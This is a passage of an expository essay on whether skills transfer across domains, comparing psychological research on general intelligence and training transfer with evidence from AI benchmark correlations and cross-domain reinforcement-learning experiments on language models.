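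Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared how clever schoolchildren seemed to people who knew them with how finely the children could tell apart musical pitches, shades of light and weights. At a village school, all nine correlations between the judgements and the sensory tests were positive, with an average of 0.38. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

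Spearman reasoned that rough measurements make a relationship look weaker than it is. He therefore divided the average by a number that reflected how well the judgements agreed with one another (0.55) and how well the sensory tests did (0.25):

0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.0

Spearman concluded that cleverness and fine senses have a common element, which he called general intelligence. The perfect correlation he reported between the two is hard to believe, given such rough tests. But a century later, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reported wide agreement that mental abilities form a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and narrower abilities beneath it. The narrower abilities improve predictions. Spearman had also found signs of them, since what two Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what two French exercises had in common.

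In a simple version of the theory, a person's score on a test is

score = *a* × *g* + *s*

where *g* is the person's level on the general factor, *a* is how strongly the test depends on it, and *s* is skill specific to that test. If everything is in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *a* values, so tests with values of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. The general factor describes a pattern in scores. Spearman left the question of what produces the pattern to later research.

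### Mental ability and job performance

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. They estimated that scores on tests of general mental ability correlate with job performance at 0.51. Squaring this estimate gives the share of the variation in workers' performance that mental ability accounted for, about 26 percent.

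The estimate came from studies of a test that US employment offices used, and it is about twice the correlation of 0.25 observed in those studies. Researchers usually adjust such correlations upwards for two reasons. The first is that supervisors' ratings are a rough measure of performance, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Correcting for this raises 0.25 to about 0.32. The second reason is range restriction. If a bank hires only applicants with high scores, its employees' scores will be close together and will be a poor guide to who performs best, even if the test would have worked well on all the applicants.

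In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier researchers, including themselves, corrected far too much for range restriction. In about 80 percent of the employment-office studies, researchers had tested people who already had the job and had been hired some other way, such as by interview. Interview results correlate only weakly with mental ability, so hiring by interview barely narrows the range of test scores.

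Sackett and colleagues calculated that if employers hired the best 30 percent of applicants using a method that correlated with the test at 0.5, about the highest figure they could find, employees' scores would still be 90 percent as spread out as applicants' scores. The 0.51 estimate assumed 67 percent, and a later set of 264 similar studies gave 94 percent. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction, averaged their result with those of two other reviews, and arrived at a correlation of 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports an even lower correlation of 0.22, based on 40,740 workers in studies from this century.

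In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) object that supervisors' ratings are the wrong thing to predict. They reanalysed an older set of studies and found that mental ability correlated at 0.27 with ratings and at 0.49 with hands-on tests of the work. The dispute continued in 2025 with *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues.

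| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variance | Chance that an above-average scorer is an above-average performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 review | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Same kind of studies, with a smaller correction | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| Older studies using hands-on tests | 0.49 | 24% | 66% |

The last column assumes that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Even with the 1998 estimate, much of the difference in people's performance is due to other causes by this measure.

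Hands-on tests probably measure domain competence better than supervisors' ratings do, because a rating also depends on how well the supervisor and worker get on and how much of the work the supervisor sees. Most of the employment-office studies covered entry-level work. Cucina and Hayes found that only 4 percent involved jobs requiring a degree, so the best-known estimate provides little evidence about scientists or executives.

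### What practice improves

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had six people estimate the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. With practice, they became much better at judging rectangles, but five of them improved less at judging other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only where the two tasks have identical elements. The sixth person's results fit this explanation, because that person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it with any shape.

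Later researchers ran much larger trials. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess, learned music, or practised working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The measured gains depended heavily on the type of control group. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active one take up another new activity. Active groups matter because expecting to improve or enjoying the novelty may itself raise children's test scores. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

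| Training | Skill tested | Gain over passive controls | Gain over active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | School subjects and mental abilities | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | School subjects and other mental abilities | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Chess | School subjects and mental abilities | 0.34 (nearly all studies) | 0.10 (one study) |

Most of the apparent far transfer from music training disappears when the other children also get something new to do. The gain falls from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.03. A gain of 0.25 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, while 0.03 would move the child to about the 51st. Near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks hardly changes when the comparison group also gets a new activity.

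Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, extended the analysis to video games and to adults, drawing on 14 earlier meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only studies with active controls and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. They also found that chance could explain all the differences between kinds of training, although many researchers in the field expect some kinds to work better than others. These results are strong evidence against brain-training products but weaker evidence about broad education, because most of the programmes were short and narrow compared with years of schooling.

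### Why ability predicts success when practice doesn't spread

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, but learning chess does little or nothing to raise those scores. Sala and Gobet attribute the gap to people with high ability being more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Practice mostly builds skills specific to the game. For example, a strong player recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge doesn't help with algebra.

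In terms of the earlier formula, a chess course raises *s* for chess but not *g*. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both chess and mathematics, so that skill at one correlates with skill at the other at 0.25. Someone two standard deviations above average at chess will then be, on average, half a standard deviation above average at mathematics. But if a course raises an ordinary child's chess by two standard deviations through practice alone, the child's mathematics won't change. Chess results could therefore help a school find promising mathematicians even if teaching chess didn't produce more of them.

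Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that the experiments tested how well people performed a second task, but not how quickly they could learn it. A child who scores no higher in mathematics after a year of chess might still learn next year's mathematics faster. That would matter to Ngo's argument, which depends on an AI adapting quickly to an unfamiliar role.

### Future scientists and past presidents

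Two bodies of research look at roles that Ngo expects to require transfer. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes a project that has followed more than 5,000 people who showed exceptional ability when young. Most had taken the SAT, a US university entrance test, at about 12 or 13. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that, forty years on, members of two of the project's cohorts had secured 681 patents and published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles. In these cohorts, 4.1 percent had earned tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organisations.

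A group chosen by early test scores went on to succeed in very different careers, which fits the idea of a general factor. But the totals don't compare the group with children from similar families and schools who had lower scores. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, made a more informative comparison among 1,975 people who had all scored in the top 1 percent at age 13. By age 33, those with higher scores had more of the achievements the study counted, including doctorates and patents.

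Neither comparison isolates the effect of ability. The project's researchers also developed educational programmes for gifted children, so some of the participants' success may have come from extra teaching and encouragement. Many sciences use mathematics, so success in them is sometimes fairly near transfer from mathematical skill. About 96 percent of the two cohorts did not have tenure at a major research university, though many had presumably never wanted it.

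The evidence on presidents is much thinner. Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, openness, intellectual brilliance, and leadership*, estimated IQs for 42 US presidents and compared them with ratings of how well each had led. The correlations were between 0.31 and 0.35, according to the blog post *A high IQ for a Prez ain't THAT important* (2009). Estimated IQ therefore accounted for about 11 percent of the variance in the ratings. With only 42 presidents, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.58, even if every IQ were exact.

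The IQs were far from exact. Simonton had IQ estimates for only eight of the presidents and used ratings of intellectual brilliance and openness to fill the gaps. People who rate a president's mind may also be influenced by what they know of his achievements, which would make the link look stronger. Range restriction could make it look weaker, because everyone in the study had already become president. In other work, Simonton found that presidents rated higher in intellectual brilliance tended to be more esteemed by historians but less successful at elections. If that is right, some of the qualities that help a person govern don't help them get elected.

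### Experts who predict politics

In a project that ran for almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political and economic experts to predict events, then checked who was right. He gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was (*Expert Political Judgment*).

The experts made about 28,000 predictions. These were often only slightly better than chance and usually less accurate than simple formulas that extrapolated from the past, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field. Knowledge still had some value, since non-experts did even worse, as *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* points out.

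Tetlock's result lowers the standard an AI would have to reach to match human experts at political forecasting. It also counts against the idea that long experience in politics reliably produces foresight. But besides predicting growth, a finance minister must choose a policy, win support for it and change it when it fails, and Tetlock's questions did not measure those skills.

### Applying the findings to AI

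Studies that compare people cannot measure the value of abilities that everyone has. If every clerk in an office can read, reading explains none of the variation in their performance, even though they all need it to do the job. Ngo's argument is largely about shared abilities, such as language and fast learning. A correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance is therefore weak evidence for or against it.

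The training experiments cast more doubt on the laboratories' bet that practice on many checkable tasks will produce a general problem solver, because practice in people has mostly improved the skill practised and closely related ones. But a child on a chess course spends a limited time on one activity, with a brain that evolution and years of experience have already shaped. A developer can train a model in thousands of varied environments, and the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other work. This training might therefore raise the model's equivalent of *g*, although Gobet and Sala found that no cognitive training could raise *g* in people. It might also damage skills the model already had. Only experiments on models can show how often each happens.

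High test scores also mean something different in a model. Few people can practise for an exam on tens of thousands of similar questions, so a candidate's marks partly reflect a general ability that will be useful elsewhere. A model may have had that much practice, so its marks could reflect mostly *s*. Even if a general factor turns up in AI test scores, researchers would still have to measure how well it predicts a model's work. Evidence that a test predicts how well people will do a job is no reason to expect it to predict a model's performance equally well.

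## Whether one ability lies behind AI test scores

AI test scores show a general factor. Models that are better than others at mathematics are usually also better at programming, science questions and puzzles, and a single number for each model predicts most of its results fairly well. If that number measures one ability that training can raise, a stronger model should also be stronger in professions its developer ignored. But the same pattern would appear if developers had worked on mathematics, programming and everything else at the same time.

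### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability, because models below that range all score near zero and models above it all score near 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*).

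Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak models, rises in the middle and flattens out near 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), the machine-learning test WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles:

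| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the observed scores. It does not use a model's release date or developer. The units are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

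Ho and colleagues assume a single ability for simplicity and say the assumption is false, but it still works quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variance on average. They also compared models' abilities with their time horizons, which the research group METR defines by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. A model's ability predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

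Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as would be expected of a model scoring 160 overall. The indices cannot show which field has advanced fastest, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

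### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI has also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Models that rank high in one category, such as mathematics, therefore also tend to rank high in another, such as coding.

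Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, called the first component, and calculates how much of the total variance this sum accounts for. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The formula follows from adding up variances. In standard units, each test has a variance of 1, so *k* tests have a total variance of *k*. If every test gets a weight of 1/√*k*, the squared weights add up to 1. The weighted sum then has a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, because each test contributes its own variance and its correlations with the other *k* − 1 tests. For 15 tests that correlate at 0.68, the first component's share is (1 + 14 × 0.68) / 15, or about 70 percent. If the tests were unrelated, it would be about 7 percent.

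Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran the analysis on the data behind the index and reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component accounted for only about half the variance. A larger number of tests cannot explain the gap, since 30 tests that correlate at 0.68 would still have a first component accounting for 69 percent of the variance. With 30 tests, a share of one half implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

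Burnham's selection of data probably explains part of the difference. He used only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, which removed many of the old, weak models that raise correlations. He also estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models, which could have moved the share in either direction. The formula gives only a rough idea of what to expect, because 0.68 is a median of rank correlations from a smaller set of benchmarks.

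All the main benchmarks have similar, positive weights in Burnham's first component, so it resembles an average of them all. The second component is much smaller and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Its weights are positive for tasks that take many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative for video and very hard mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised this pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

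Anthropic had focused on programming tasks that a model does on its own, and its models at the time did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers this slight evidence that skills carry over only partly from one area to another.

### Two explanations

Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of those abilities.

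AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. DeepMind's Go program could only play Go, while early language models trained to predict ordinary web text outperformed systems built specially for translation, summarising and similar tasks.

If a developer spreads its money, data and computing power over every field, correlations between test scores cannot show whether the scores reflect one ability of the model or the developer's total effort. In the formula used for people, score = *a* × *g* + *s*, *g* can stand for either. Two tests with *a* values of 0.8 and 0.85 correlate at 0.68 in both cases. The two explanations would predict different scores only if a developer left one field out of its training.

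Comparing models from different years makes the correlations even harder to interpret. Suppose two tests measure completely separate abilities. Among models from the same year, scores on the two tests are unrelated, and each test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If developers raise the average on both tests by 15 points a year, a sample with equal numbers of models from four successive years will show a correlation of about 0.74, close to Epoch AI's median of 0.73 for all pairs of benchmarks. The differences between the yearly averages contribute a variance of 281 on each test and the differences within a year contribute 100, and 281 / (281 + 100) ≈ 0.74.

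Real models have improved about as much as those in this example. Epoch AI puts the ability of GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and that of GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. By the index's formula, that difference raises the expected score on ARC-AGI from about 2 percent to 72 percent. METR's measurements extend from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order, a problem Epoch AI acknowledges.

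Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would remove most of this effect, but it would leave few models to compare. It would also shrink the differences between them, which lowers correlations, as range restriction does in studies of employees.

### What later analyses found

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) divided models into four periods and repeated the component analysis in each. He used four older benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, contest mathematics and programming.

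| Period of release | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models have grown more specialised since developers introduced ones that reason at length before answering. The samples are far too small to establish this, as he largely accepts. With four models and four tests, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common, and with three models at least half. The best models were also approaching full marks on some of these benchmarks. Once most models score above 90 percent, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so correlations fall whether or not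 models have specialised.

Larger or more recent datasets still show a dominant general factor, at least on the benchmarks that researchers commonly use. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 79.4 percent of the variance in a snapshot of leading models.

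It is also useful for prediction. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembles scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the table empty. It uses two underlying dimensions to predict withheld scores, with a median error of 4.6 points. A company choosing a model could save a lot of testing this way. But the method relies on other models' results on the same benchmark, so it cannot predict performance in a profession for which nobody has written a test. The method would also work in the contingent world, as long as developers kept dividing their efforts similarly.

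The general factor may partly reflect the size of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Using results from a public leaderboard, Kearns found that the dominant factor largely reflected the number of weights in a language model. He then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and these abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and performance.

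Size is compatible with both of Burnham's worlds, however, because a larger network might be better at reasoning in general or might have room for more separate skills. Kearns's result does show that a general factor in AI scores can come largely from a design choice, in this case the number of parameters. Researchers studying people have no equivalent published figure to correct for.

Adding people to the comparison makes a single scale much less convincing. In the summer of 2026, researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities instead of one and included human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite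 pattern, and no single scale can account for both patterns.

This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did. The number of abilities is much less certain, because the researchers had only 6 percent of the possible scores and needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs reached a different solution. They estimated that, as of late August 2026, models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge but still trailed experts on abstract puzzles. The puzzle estimate predates GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on the ARC puzzles. Still, a model's position on a scale built from AI scores cannot be converted directly into a level of human professional skill, which matters for predictions about jobs.

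Benchmark scores may also correlate because the questions require some of the same skills. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) introduces a method for examining benchmarks one question at a time, and gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark for detecting social stereotypes. A question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber tests for age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence. Similarly, if a legal test and a medical test both require careful reading, better reading will raise both scores. That would be real transfer, but it might not extend to negotiating a settlement or examining a patient. Critics of Spearman have long explained the human general factor in a similar way, as the result of overlapping skills.

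Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop looking for an underlying intelligence and instead measure how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks, including how its success declines as tasks get harder. This approach suits someone choosing between existing models. It helps less in predicting how a model will do in a profession the tasks don't cover, because that depends on why the model succeeded on the tasks it was given.

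### Testing models on an unfamiliar board game

Burnham suggested testing models on an unusual task they had not been trained on, then checking whether the scores followed the general component. He expected that they would in the deep world, but that in the contingent world they would lag until developers started training for that kind of task. He foresaw two difficulties: outsiders rarely know what a model has been trained on, and benchmarks on which leading models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

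In July 2026, Epoch AI published a plausible candidate, EBR-bench. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the section used. Models received the rules, could take notes, and played 10 or 30 games, of which only the last fifth counted.

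The first results favoured the contingent reading. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over repeated games and stayed far below an expert's score of 20. The models also played carelessly. "Fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and random play lost 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. Both models scored somewhat higher than their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level. Epoch AI concluded that training data still limited the models considerably.

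Within three months, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's designers. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let a player bypass much of the game's strategy. The best of the human players Epoch AI had recruited for comparison had also used the card, and earlier models had played it without discovering its full potential.

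Models have also begun to learn from repeated play. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting when it had ten games instead of two, and other leading models completed two or three more. It also reports that leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

GPT-6 Astra made a large gain on an obscure game and also improved at mathematics and office work, as the deep reading predicts. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games, and EBR-bench had been public for about two months when the model came out. Epoch AI itself thought focused training could probably raise scores.

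EBR-bench is therefore only a partial version of the test Burnham wanted. Epoch AI plots EBR-bench scores against the ECI, but EBR-bench is one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so the two are not fully independent. Newer models also tend to score higher on both, which would produce a correlation even if the abilities were separate. Epoch AI also looked for a game at which models started out weak, so the poor results in July partly reflect how it chose the game.

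Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) deals with one of these problems by keeping its game secret, which makes it hard for developers to prepare their models for it. The benchmark has 100 positions, each with a single best move. But the game is a variant of a well-known one that may be in the models' training data, and the benchmark is also part of the ECI. A stronger test would use several secret, unfamiliar games, leave them out of the index, and compare models released within a few months of each other.

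## What happens when models are trained in one field and tested in another

A model may score well in many fields because it has one shared ability or because its developer worked on every field at once. Training experiments can separate these explanations, which correlations between test scores cannot do, because researchers choose what the model is trained on. In most of these experiments, researchers take an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), give it extra reinforcement learning in a single field, and compare its scores before and after, in that field and in others.

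The results are easiest to compare as a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = gain outside the training field / gain inside it

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepScaleR, a small model already trained on mathematics. The training had raised its mathematics scores by 5.1 percentage points and its scores in other fields by 1.7. The ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that other fields gained as much as mathematics, and a ratio below 0 would mean that scores in other fields fell (negative transfer). The ratio is meaningless if the model did not improve in the field it was trained in. Few studies publish this ratio, but readers can calculate it from the scores.

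### Eighteen published models

Hu and colleagues compared 18 open-weight models, including DeepScaleR, with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and their developers had disclosed the training data. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy reasoning in fields including medicine, law and finance.

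On average, the training raised scores by 2.87 points in the models' own fields and lowered them by 3.19 points in other fields. Results varied widely between models. Ten of the 18 improved in their own field, and of those ten, four also improved in other fields while six got worse there.

The average gain depends on two Absolute Zero Reasoner models, whose code scores rose by 30 and 25 points. Their base models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, had scored 0.5 and 5 percent on a test of simple Python programs, while a base model from the same family with 3 billion weights scored 67 percent. The larger two could probably write the programs but did not present them in a form that the grading software accepted. Without this pair, the average change across the other 16 models is −0.2 points inside the training field and −3.7 outside it, so taken together they had no gain to transfer. The comparison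 is better evidence of the damage that further training can do to a model's existing skills than of whether skills carry over.

### One field at a time

Developers had trained the 18 models in many different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used the same method and settings to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 knowledge-heavy questions.

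The copy trained in mathematics gained 3.1 points in its own field and lost 1.8 points outside it, a ratio of −0.58. The copy trained in programming also improved in its own field and declined elsewhere. The third copy got much better at its training questions but did worse overall on the medical, legal, financial and table-reading tests that represented its field. Its mathematics scores rose by about 1.4 points, nearly half the gain of the copy trained in mathematics.

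Hu and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how structured a field is. Mathematics and code follow strict rules, and training in one often helps with the other. Published models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 in knowledge-heavy reasoning. Transfer in the opposite direction looked much better, with models trained on less structured material gaining 21.4 points in mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning.

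The gain of 21.4 points is doubtful. Both models trained on finance did worse than their base models on most of the mathematics tests. The large gains came from a model that the study classes as trained to follow instructions, whose score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from 3 to 56 percent. Practice in following instructions alone is unlikely to have caused that rise. The much smaller gain of 1.4 points in the controlled experiment is more trustworthy.

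To measure how similar the fields are, the researchers had one AI model solve 1,470 of the test problems and another label each step of its reasoning as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in each field. On their measure, where 0 means identical, mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-heavy reasoning by 0.29, and code and knowledge-heavy reasoning by 0.69. The comparison resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's old finding that practice on one task helps with another where the two have identical elements. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why practice in one field would help in another but not the reverse.

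A simpler explanation is that the 1.5-billion-parameter model lacked medical facts. It answered only 26 percent of the medical exam questions correctly before the experiment, and rewards for solving equations cannot teach it pharmacology. Toby Ord's estimate of how little information a reward contains also supports this explanation.

The ratio also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model of 3 billion weights, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other fields, a ratio of 0.22. They treat this as the same result as before, because the gap between the two gains was about five points both times. But the Llama model improved in other fields while the earlier model got worse, an important difference for anyone hoping for transfer.

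### What pretraining had already taught

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, in which a model predicts what a program will do without running it. The researchers trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different field, but hardly improved at logic, simulation or table questions unless trained on that field.

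Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. Pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training in almost any field may lead a model to use knowledge it already has. In fields where it has little knowledge, it must learn something new.

They found some support for this by giving models many tries at each question. On a hard mathematics contest, the 7-billion-weight base model caught up with a version trained on all six fields once both had 64 tries, so the training had mostly helped the model find answers it could already reach. But on zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what given a list of clues, the trained model could solve puzzles that the base model missed on every try.

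Results on zebra puzzles also show that a model that is strong in mathematics may gain little in other fields. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 percent on the mathematics contest, compared with 34.9 percent for the six-field model. On the puzzles, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5 percent and the six-field model scored 45.2 percent.

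The explanation is still a hypothesis, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of each subject the pretraining text contained. The tests that gained least from practice in other fields were also the hardest, and even within mathematics and code, easy tests benefited more than difficult ones. People have also written a great deal about medicine and law, yet Hu and colleagues found that practice in mathematics or code brought no benefit in those fields. Science questions may have gained because many require calculation.

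Training on harder problems did not produce broader skill either. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the more difficult mathematics problems for training, contest scores rose by about six points, but the score on an easy programming test was nine points lower than after training on the full range of problems.

### Learning the subject or learning the format

A model that has only been pretrained often answers badly for reasons unrelated to the subject. It may leave out the final answer or put it somewhere the grading software does not check. Training in any field can correct this, which can make transfer between fields seem larger than it is.

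The problem affects *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), in which Li, Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight base model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model gained 7.3 points in mathematics and 15.0 on logic puzzles, and lost 6.9 in programming, so the ratios to the mathematics gain were 2.1 for puzzles and −0.94 for programming. It would be odd if mathematics practice helped twice as much with puzzles as with mathematics. Most of the puzzle gain came from zebra puzzles, where the score rose from 0.3 to 21.5 percent. But programming practice raised the same score to 31.2 percent, and a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions scored 31.5 percent before this training, so the base model probably needed to learn how to present its answers.

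"Knights and knaves" puzzles give more convincing evidence. In these puzzles, some characters always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. Training on mathematics raised the base model's score from 17.9 to 26.7 percent, while training on programming lowered it to 13.9 percent. These opposite effects make it less likely that formatting alone explains the improvement.

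Training on a narrow task did the most harm. Li and colleagues trained another copy only on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its average programming score fell from 67.5 to 29.6 percent. When they mixed the game with ordinary mathematics problems, the programming score fell only to 64.2 percent, and the model kept most of its improvement in mathematics.

The training method matters as well as the material. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a 14-billion-weight base model extra training on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated solutions written by a larger model.

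| Gain in points | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, medicine, planning) | 20.8 (ratio 0.80) | 15.2 (0.69) |
| The same without the planning test | 9.5 (0.36) | 0.9 (0.04) |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday facts | 7.6 (0.29) | −24.5 (−1.11) |

The planning test distorts the second row. The base model scored only 10.7 percent on it, and both methods raised the score above 65 percent, which again suggests a problem with the form of the base model's answers. With the planning test excluded, reinforcement learning still transferred about a third of its gain to other reasoning, while imitation transferred almost nothing and seriously damaged the model's ability in ordinary conversation.

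Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changed the model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so small adjustments are often enough, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by imitation filled its reasoning with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as it might when solving a difficult equation. Developers who train models mainly on other models' solutions may therefore see much less transfer than they could get by using reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems.

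### A comparison of five fields

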